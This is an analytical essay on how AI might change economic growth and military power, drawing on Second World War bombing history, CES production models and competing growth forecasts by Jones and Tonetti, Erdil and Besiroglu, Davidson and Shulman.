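Greater accuracy also makes each munition more effective, up to a limit. If one missile in five hits, perfect accuracy has the same effect as firing five times as many missiles. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which inspected German plants and records and questioned German leaders at the end of the Second World War, found that only about 20% of bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The figure reached 70% in February 1945, so three and a half times as many bombs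 from a given load landed in the target area. Better technique doesn't explain all of this improvement, because bombing was also most accurate in clear weather and against light defences.

The Survey's account of the submarine war shows both kinds of bottleneck. Finding submarines at sea had been a large part of the problem, and in early 1943 ships working with long-range aircraft that carried radar raised German submarine losses to catastrophic levels. Better reconnaissance would have added almost nothing against submarines in harbour, because everyone knew where they were and the bombs could not penetrate the 12-foot-thick concrete roofs above them.

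Difficulty finding targets limited what British night bombers tried to attack. Early in the Second World War they tried to bomb oil, aluminium and aircraft plants, but could not find them often enough and turned to whole cities instead. When new navigational techniques arrived in 1944, part of the force returned to industrial targets, with notable success.

### When the enemy responds

An army that faces better surveillance can put out decoys. If all real targets are alike and there are nine convincing decoys for each one, 50 missiles destroy only five real targets. Finding more objects doesn't help, because nine out of ten of those are decoys too. An AI that could tell the decoys from the real targets would raise the number destroyed back to 50. The accuracy of target-finding then matters more than the number of objects it finds, much as better predictions matter more than extra candidates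 in drug trials.

The enemy can also jam sensors and radio links. If jamming cuts the number of targets found from 1,000 to 100, an army with 50 missiles and identical targets does as much damage as before, because it still finds more targets than it can attack. The same jamming would leave an army that found only 10 targets with one. Search capacity that seems useless in peacetime can therefore protect an army against countermeasures. If targets differ in value and the army with 50 missiles attacks the best ones it finds, jamming cuts the damage it does by more than half, but it still does more damage than if all targets were alike.

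*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) cites an estimate that Allied electronic countermeasures made German anti-aircraft fire 70% to 75% less effective. If damage was proportional to the number of guns, Germany would have needed three to four times as many guns to do the same damage.

If hiding and dispersal brought the number of targets found back to 10, the search would again be the bottleneck, with an elasticity of 100%. This doesn't happen in drug discovery, where a problem that chemists have solved stays solved. In war, a task can become less important as AI improves and then more important again when the enemy adapts, so a single measurement of σ would soon be out of date.

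### The ball-bearing raids of 1943

Military planners look for an input that the enemy can't do without, so that they can create a bottleneck by attacking it. In the Second World War, ball bearings seemed an ideal target because engines, vehicles and machine tools all need them. About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. In June 1943 the Allied bombing plan made the German aircraft industry its first priority and ball bearings a complementary target.

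American bombers raided Schweinfurt in August and October 1943, as Cartwright recounts in *The Schweinfurt-Regensburg Raids*. More than a fifth of the aircraft in the October raid did not return, and the attacks stopped until fighters with enough range could escort the bombers. WW2DB's *Schweinfurt Ball Bearing Factories* lists 22 attacks on the town during the war, totaling 7,933 tons of bombs. That is about 0.3% of the tonnage Allied aircraft dropped in the European war.

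The Survey found no evidence that the attacks on ball-bearing factories had a measurable effect on essential war production. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, calls them "sadly useless" in Outlook India's *Corporate Power*. He recalls that Germany built more fighter aircraft in early 1944, after major bombing, than before.

Germany could adjust because its economy was far from fully mobilised. According to the Survey, many factories worked a single shift, machinery was partly unused, inventories were high, and there were enough workers to repair damage with little loss of essential production. Managers moved bearing production to other sites, manufacturers drew on stocks, and engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing.

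The economist Mancur Olson later analysed the choice of bombing targets in these terms. An industry can make something that every weapon needs and still be a poor target if the enemy can easily get round the loss by using stocks, substitutes and new designs. Stocks give the enemy time to develop substitutes and new designs. With three months' supply in store, losing half of production causes no shortage for six months, and by then engineers may have found a way to use fewer bearings.

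A CES function shows how an input can be essential while a large loss of it does little harm. Suppose bearings make up 1% of the cost of war production and σ is 0.3, the low value that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks in the whole economy. Without any bearings, output would be zero. With everything else unchanged, though, the losses are:

| Share of bearings lost | Share of war production lost |
|---|---|
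| 50% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 93% |

In this example, destroying half of an essential input barely harms the enemy, while destroying nine tenths would be a disaster. The cost share is only illustrative, but the pattern may explain why well-informed people disagreed about the raids. The respondent in an interview reproduced in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) says that attacks on the chemical industry alone would have left Germany defenceless, and names ball bearings and power stations as similar targets. Someone could believe that about a sustained campaign and still accept that the actual raids failed. Arthur Harris, who led Britain's bombers, dismissed such bottlenecks as "panacea targets", though Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt* suggests that his objections reflected his unwillingness more than his aircraft's limits.

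Some inputs leave less room for adjustment. Ding and Dafoe quote the Survey's judgement that a systematic attack on Germany's electricity supply would have severely crippled its war industry. Factories can store bearings for months, but they can't store electricity in any quantity. The Allies never made electricity a sustained priority, so the Survey's judgement remains a guess, and planners had been just as confident about ball bearings.

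The raids are a reason to be cautious about claiming that AI, or any other single input, is indispensable to an army. We can't conclude much from an army's current dependence on an input until we know how much of it an enemy could take away, for how long, and what the army would do in the meantime.

### What armies do with AI

There is little public evidence on the military effects of AI. Secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature AI planning systems are, according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), whose authors include researchers at South Korea's defence ministry and its Agency for Defense Development. The paper cites reports that the American military has integrated Anthropic's Claude into its Maven Smart System, where it helps analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets.

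Prioritising is the part of target-finding that kept its value when missiles were scarce. If Claude ranks targets well, each munition achieves more, while a system that only added to a long list of targets would contribute much less. But Park and colleagues give no figures for how much the choice of targets improved, and nobody can infer that from an army's use of the system.

Park and colleagues also describe uses in logistics, object detection, autonomous vehicles and drone communications that have to work under jamming. They propose AI that helps staff officers plan an operation. The officers analyse the mission, draw up possible courses of action, test them in simulated battles and choose one. Every step depends on a forecast of what the enemy will do, and Park and colleagues warn that a wrong forecast can ruin the resulting plan. This resembles Kremer's O-ring model, in which a mistake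 in one task lowers the value of all the others. An AI that produces a hundred plans in the time it once took to produce one adds little if they all rest on the same mistaken forecast.

Faster planning also helps only if the troops can carry out the plans in time. Cutting planning time from a day to an hour helps a great deal when the artillery is ready and the targets are moving, but much less when the ammunition will take three days to arrive.

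### Slow and broad change

Ding and Dafoe argue that forecasters are wrong to concentrate on individual AI weapons. They compare AI with electricity, a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses nearly everywhere and depends on many complementary inventions. In their account, such technologies change armies through many separate improvements and through industry, and most of the effect comes late.

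The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy by itself. The large gains came once factories gave each machine its own motor and changed their layout to suit. An early estimate of electricity's importance, made when factories had only swapped one power source for another, would have been far too low. Ding and Dafoe conclude that the benefits of a general-purpose technology can't be modelled as cheaper inputs to an unchanged production function. This is a serious objection to any forecast that holds σ and the task weights fixed, including the target-finding example.

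Militaries were slow to adopt new technology for similar reasons. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. People also misjudged how radio would matter in war. Popular writers expected death rays, while Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who did much to electrify the American fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness. But in the First World War, radio intelligence was crucial in the fight against German submarines.

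Electricity also raised military power by making factories more productive. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 aircraft at the start of the First World War and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Electricity was only one cause of that increase, but the increase shows why the fixed supply of missiles in the target-finding example holds only in the short run. AI that improved missile factories could do more for an army than AI that found another thousand targets.

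Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to favour countries with a strong industrial base in that technology, because so much depends on civilian industry. They compare Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Russia had little electrical industry, and poor communications contributed to its defeat at Tannenberg in 1914, where Germany captured 100,000 men. Yet Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. Ding and Dafoe take this as evidence that general backwardness doesn't explain Russia's failure with electricity. The comparison is clever but imperfect, since Russia's submarines also suffered when the war cut off their supply of German engines, and two countries are a small sample.

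If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe add that newer technologies may spread faster. The use of Claude in Maven doesn't contradict them, because they don't count a single application as a transformation. The British fleet already carried radio in 1900, before electricity had its full military effects. But they wrote in 2021, before AI could write most of its own software. Unlike electricity, AI may be able to do some of the work of adapting an army to its use. The army would still have to wait for factories to produce the missiles and for officers to change how they fight.

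## What the distinction changes in forecasts of growth

Most forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth model the whole economy with one CES function, so a single elasticity of substitution (σ) describes both how producers combine tasks and how buyers choose among products. This may make a GDP prediction only slightly less accurate, but it makes the forecast an unreliable guide to research or military strength.

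Take again a task that becomes a hundred times cheaper. It makes up half the cost of a goal, and people spend 20% of their money on the goal. As before, σ describes the technique of production and η describes tastes. If D₀ is the goal's original 20% share and G is the factor by which the goal becomes cheaper, total consumption rises by a factor of:

[(1 − D₀) + D₀·G^(η−1)]^(1/(η−1))

| σ (technique) | η (tastes) | How much more of the goal a fixed budget buys | Growth in total consumption |
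|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.3 times | 21% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.3 times | 46% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50 times | 46% |
| 2 | 2 | 50 times | elevenfold |

The economy grows by 46% in both the second and third rows. A forecaster who fitted a single CES function to either row would get an elasticity of about 0.9, although the technical elasticity is 0.5 in the second row and 2 in the third. A laboratory or an army with a fixed budget gets 3.3 times as much of its goal in the second row and 50 times as much in the third, and it could not work out which to expect from even a perfect forecast of GDP.

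### The case for slow growth

Jones and Tonetti base their forecast on an account of past growth. They start from total factor productivity (output relative to inputs) and split its growth into two parts:

productivity growth = B + s × (m − p)

Here m is the yearly rate at which machines get better at the tasks they do, p is the same rate for people, and s is the share of income that goes to capital. The baseline, B, is p plus all other sources of growth. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2% a year and s averaged 35%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. That leaves a baseline of about −0.1%, so practically all of the growth came from this difference.

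The baseline comes from the rate at which machines took over tasks. When machines take over a task, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, so labour looks more productive even if nobody has become better at anything. Measured this way, labour's productivity grew by 2.3% a year. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which contributes 1.7%/(1 − σ) to that growth. With σ at 0.3, the contribution is 2.4%, slightly more than the full 2.3%.

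The same equation explains why freezing automation at its 1950 level would have eliminated 87% of productivity growth. Machines would have kept improving, but only at their old tasks, and those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have been almost nothing by 2023, instead of the actual 42%. Because the equation multiplies the rate of improvement by that share, even very fast improvement would have added little to growth.

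The 87% depends on σ, and even more on the list of automated tasks that ChatGPT compiled. The loss rises from 57% with σ at 0.1 to 134% with σ at 0.5. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without new automation. If machines took over tasks at half the rate in ChatGPT's list, their lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the baseline accounts for nearly all of the growth.

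Demand effects also enter the calculation, because the equation uses shares of income, which for private business as a whole depend partly on what people buy. If families spend less on factory goods because they have enough of them, capital may lose income for a reason unrelated to how tasks combine in production. Estimates for single industries come closer to measuring a pure supply effect. If automation had stayed at its 1987 level, later productivity growth would have been 57% lower in motor vehicles, 50% lower in retail and in software, and 20% lower in computers, though these figures cover only thirty years.

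To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy spends part of its output on research. Each 1% increase in the stock of ideas makes machines about 4% more productive and people 0.5% more productive. Better machines take over more tasks, output rises, and research gets more money. Growth therefore accelerates, but only to 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant.

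That figure has changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti put the gain in 2060 at 19% in a January 2026 draft and 13% in March, and Charles Jones showed about 15% in slides from May. All three estimates are small. Conversable Economist concludes from Jones's work that AI will have a modest effect on growth for a decade or two.

Long-run growth is far less settled. Jones and Tonetti consider three futures in which growth looks almost the same for 75 years. After that, it fades if people always do 3% of tasks, explodes if machines eventually do everything, and keeps rising if the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

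In the intermediate case, the outcome depends on how strongly growth feeds back on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with:

Φ ≈ [p + x/(1 − σ)] / g

Here p is people's yearly improvement (0.5%), x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year (1.7%), and g is the initial growth of total output (3%). If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes. With σ at 0.3, Φ is almost exactly 1. If nothing else changed, a σ of 0.5 would raise Φ to 1.3 and a σ of 0.2 would lower it to about 0.9. So the slow forecast for the next few decades is fairly robust within the model, but we can't use the same model to determine whether an explosion follows.

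Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry. In this scenario, Φ is about 2 and growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In an even faster version in the May slides, growth reaches 13%.

### Which tasks remain

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may do for several more decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. All of these can be weak links in a model of GDP, but most are not weak links for a narrower goal.

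Professional sport holds back GDP only because people want to watch it and would not accept unlimited software instead. This is a demand effect, since designing a drug or building a missile doesn't require athletes. Care for dementia patients is similar, although a country with too few carers may lose some of its engineers to looking after their parents. Electrical rewiring has a supply effect, because laboratories and arms factories need working electricity too. Tasks that only humans can do might therefore stop limiting a chip maker long before they stop limiting the whole economy.

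Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts that something may prevent automation in fields such as dementia care or sport, but expects those tasks to be irrelevant to the expansion of Elon Musk's companies. It predicts that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. It also notes that the data behind the slow forecast end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of recent AI.

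The argument here depends almost entirely on the prediction about robots, and the evidence for that prediction is thin. The post extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests to physical work and cites a few demonstrations of robot dexterity. Its point about the data is stronger. The post dates AI's break with the past to about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. A forecast fitted to seventy years of automation could easily miss a change that has hardly begun to affect the economy.

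Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the January model for assuming that a new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion, so that nobody can aim research at the tasks that hold output back. In practice, bottleneck tasks are expensive, so companies have a strong incentive to work on them. If aiming research at these tasks doubled the rate at which machines take over tasks from 1.7% to 3.4% a year, Φ would rise from about 1 to about 1.8, close to its value in the computer scenario.

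Whoever pays for research influences which bottlenecks it addresses. Prices lead companies to work on whatever consumers lack, such as care for the elderly. A defence ministry would choose other tasks, so innovation could remove the limits on military production while the limits on GDP remained, or the other way round.

Coey's other main objection is that the January model leaves out AI that directly improves AI. In the model, ideas lead to more research only by raising output, part of which pays for researchers, and ideas about AI are treated like any others. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that investment could expand. Coey also suggests that AI may change how research works, by helping scientists combine earlier findings and choose better hypotheses, in which case estimates from past decades would no longer apply.

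These are sound objections to the model's structure, but Coey doesn't calculate how much they would change the forecast, and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. Jones and Tonetti have not published a direct reply. Their March draft, dated eighteen days after Coey's post, adds the computer-industry scenario, which allows much faster progress. The draft keeps the single stock of ideas, so research still can't concentrate on bottlenecks or on AI.

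### The case for fast growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year. It gives several reasons to expect such growth if AI can do most human work, and one of them allows for people remaining essential.

Suppose AI makes 90% of tasks practically free and people still have to do the other 10%. Tasks are complements with ρ at −1, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5. At first every task gets one unit of input and output is 1. Once the automated tasks are unlimited, they drop out of the CES function. If the people doing the remaining tasks get no help, output is:

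(0.1 × 1⁻¹)⁻¹ = 10

If everyone whose work AI has taken over moves to the remaining tasks, each of those gets ten times as much input, and output is:

(0.1 × 10⁻¹)⁻¹ = 100

If f is the share of tasks left to people, output rises by a factor of f^(−σ/(1−σ)) when people stay in their original tasks, and by f^(−1/(1−σ)) when those whose tasks are automated move to the remaining ones. Moving therefore raises output by a further factor of 1/f, whatever the value of σ.

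| σ | 10% of tasks left, people stay put | 10% left, people move | 25% left, people stay put | 25% left, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 18 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.45 | 6.6 | 66 | 3.1 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 4 | 16 |

A hundredfold rise over ten years is growth of 58% a year, while a tenfold rise is 26%, just short of explosive. So with σ at 0.5, whether growth is explosive depends on whether people can change jobs.

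The same choice affects one of Jones and Tonetti's calculations. They find that, with σ at 0.3 and everything else held fixed, unlimited productivity in cognitive tasks worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than a fifth. If the workers and other inputs this frees could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, GDP would rise by nearly 80%.

Erdil and Besiroglu support their choice of σ with a study of the American economy that found values between 0.45 and 0.87. But the study measured how easily capital replaces labour, so its values are upper limits for σ among tasks. An estimate for the whole economy also includes the effect of customers switching to products that need less labour, which is a demand effect. For both reasons, σ among tasks may be below 0.45.

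The top of the range is hard to use. At a σ of 0.87, the formula gives a nearly 50-million-fold rise, because unlimited output of some tasks can then make up for almost any shortage of the others. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the assumption of infinite productivity exaggerates the gain in such cases. If AI added no more than nine times the input people now provide to each task, total output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

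A lower σ weakens their argument less than one might expect. With σ at 0.3, moving people still gives a 27-fold rise, or 39% a year over ten years. Jones and Tonetti use the same σ and get growth of 2% to 3%, because in their main case automation is slow. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, only 10% are left after about 135 years, and a 27-fold rise over that period is growth of 2.4% a year. With σ at 0.5, it would be 3.4%. The two sides disagree mostly about how fast machines will take over tasks, and much less about how strongly tasks complement one another.

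They also agree that the largest gains come late. With σ at 0.5 and people free to move between tasks, automating another 1% of the original tasks raises output by about 2% at the start and by 23% when people still do a tenth of the tasks. Output quadruples when the human share falls from 2% to 1%. Slow growth today is therefore weak evidence about growth near the end of automation.

A CES function leaves out satiation, which is a serious gap when output rises a hundredfold. If the last 10% of tasks are teaching small children, nursing and live performance, ten times as many people could do this work. But a kindergarten with ten times as many teachers isn't ten times as good, and past some point parents would prefer not to add another. If the remaining tasks are in construction or mining, extra workers are more likely to help, because people and companies could use far more buildings and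 metal.

Natural resources also limit growth, but those limits are distant. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up. They consider this part of their argument weaker than the rest, because nobody knows what share of tasks AI will leave unautomated and because the rise could take many decades. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

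### Nannies, the Mona Lisa and weather forecasts

People who doubt that AI will transform the economy often name a service they think only humans can provide. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman responds to the claim that nobody would want a robot nanny by imagining one that is available day and night, knows the child well, has learned from millions of other children and never loses patience. If incomes are fairly equal, parents have to work about an hour to pay for an hour of a human nanny's time. Shulman doubts that many would spend all day looking after other people's children to pay for worse care for their own.

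This is an argument about demand, because it concerns whether parents would accept a substitute and so how large a share of spending human childcare would keep. That share also depends on Shulman's assumption about incomes. If a few owners of AI were far richer than everyone else, human nannies would be cheap for them, and some might hire one as a luxury. Whatever its size, that share would have little effect on how quickly a laboratory could find a drug.

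Robots can't make another original Mona Lisa, and visitors don't queue to see a copy, even a perfect one. As people get richer, they may bid up the price of a ticket, and in principle such tickets could take up most of their spending. Suppose tickets to unique originals came to make up 99% of spending while everything else grew by 30% a year. Measured growth would be only about 0.3% a year, because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. This would be an extreme case of the Baumol effect, and entirely a demand effect. Output of chips, medicines and weapons would still double about every two and a half years.

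A fast-growing sector's share of the economy can also rise. Suppose a sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles its output every year while the rest stands still. Total growth in the first year would be only 1%, so the sector would be easy to overlook. After about thirteen years, it would make up 99% of the economy at constant prices, and the economy would be about a hundred times as large as at the start.

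Whether prices stay constant depends on what buyers want and how the sector produces its goods. If people soon have enough of what the sector makes, the price collapses and the sector's share of spending falls, which is a demand effect. If the sector needs an input from the stagnant 99%, such as electricity from an overloaded grid, a supply effect stops its growth. A sector of robots and factories that mostly builds more robots and factories could avoid both problems for a while, since it would be its own main customer and supplier.

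Shulman explains along these lines why computers have done so little for growth. Computers soon did vastly more arithmetic than human calculators had, but arithmetic had diminishing returns while other inputs lagged behind. By contrast, doubling a country's population adds every kind of work at once, given time to build more capital. He estimates that each doubling of computing power has brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue, and expects this to rise to a full doubling or more as AI learns to do more kinds of work.

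His explanation is about supply, but his evidence is revenue, which also depends on demand for computing. A rise in chip makers' revenue growth from 20% to 100% would not show which limit had eased.

Shulman accepts that no amount of intelligence can achieve some goals. Because weather is chaotic, he thinks an economy a trillion times larger might extend local forecasts by only a week or so, but he argues that this doesn't stop anyone from building more factories. That is true for GDP, but a navy that needed to know the weather a month ahead still couldn't, however fast the economy grew. Here a supply effect blocks a narrow goal but barely affects total output, the reverse of what happens with the Mona Lisa.

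### Feedback between sectors

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model already has separate research functions for hardware and software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops a more general model in which progress in each sector can make research in the others more productive. Better chips help software researchers, for example, and better software helps people design chips. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research.

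Such loops can together produce an explosion that none would produce alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of software quality speeds up software research enough to bring another 0.8 of a doubling. Progress then fades out, because each round is smaller than the last. Now suppose each doubling of software quality also brings 0.3 of a doubling in hardware, and each doubling in hardware brings 0.8 of a doubling in software. The effect through hardware adds 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, for a total of 1.04. Each round is now slightly larger than the last, so growth accelerates.

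In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, plus automating just 5% of other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite. A real economy would run short of energy or materials before reaching that point, but the model implies extremely fast growth beforehand. The result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

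That condition makes the speed of automation matter again, and Erdil and Besiroglu disagree with Jones and Tonetti about that speed. The result also assumes that AI can fully automate software research, which may require far more computing power for experiments than companies have. But part of Coey's complaint does not apply to this model, because it lets AI research progress separately from the rest of the economy.

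Demand and supply effects act on different feedback loops. The loop between chips and software depends only on technique, so it would work the same way in a state laboratory with no customers. The loop through output also needs people to want what AI produces. If consumers soon had enough of it, revenue would stop growing and companies would have less money for research, unless investors or governments provided more. A government that feared falling behind a rival might well provide it.

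### Broad automation or strategic research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work throughout the economy, not from automating research. A rough calculation supports them for GDP over the next decade or so. Suppose AI triples the pace at which research raises productivity, and assume, generously, that research is responsible for all productivity growth. Growth from this source rises from 1.2% to 3.6% a year. The economy is then about 26% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and twice as large after about thirty. If AI instead took over half of all work, people could move to the other half and do twice as much of it. If AI also doubled the amount of work done in its half, total output would double as soon as companies had adopted it.

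Strong feedback would change this comparison. If automating research leads to a singularity within six years, as in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, research outweighs everything else. Even then, automation in other sectors helps sustain the feedback loop, so the two views are less opposed than they seem.

Using AI in research could matter much more for military or technological power than its effect on GDP suggests. The forum comment about automating chip design and military technology made this point. It doesn't contradict Erdil and Barnett, because they are asking what AI will be worth to the economy. Someone could accept their whole argument and still expect the decisive advantage to come from a few laboratories.

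Broad automation matters for military power too, because armies need factories. Shulman expects AI and robots to expand industrial and military output together. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his view, a country that holds back could face rivals with economies 10, 100 and eventually 1,000 times as large as its own. A lead in research would do little to protect it against a rival that could build a thousand times as many drones.

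### GDP as a measure of power

Two countries start with economies of equal size, and each puts 5% of its workers and machines into arms. In the first, AI improves only consumer services, and GDP doubles. In the second, AI lets arms factories and military laboratories produce four times as much with the same inputs, and nothing else changes. If arms stay at 5% of spending, the second country's GDP rises by only about 7%.

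By GDP, the first country has gained far more, but the second now produces four times as many arms as the first. To catch up without better military technology, the first country would have to put 20% of its workers and machines into arms instead of 5%. It could do this because its people would still consume about 1.7 times as much as before AI. So GDP is a reasonable guide to how much power a country could build up over many years, if its workers and factories can switch, but a poor guide to who would win a war in the next year.

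GDP growth can also hide a loss of security. Charles Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, because damaging a single link can break the chain. His example is an AI with superhuman software skills helping someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In the CES function, with software at 2% of the economy and σ at 0.3, unlimited software raises GDP by only 0.9%, but losing nine tenths of existing software cuts GDP by about half. An AI that adds little to GDP by writing software could therefore do great harm by breaking it. As with the ball-bearing raids, the actual damage would depend on how long the loss lasted and how well people adapted. The formula assumes that companies don't restore backups or temporarily go back to paper, though they could do both.
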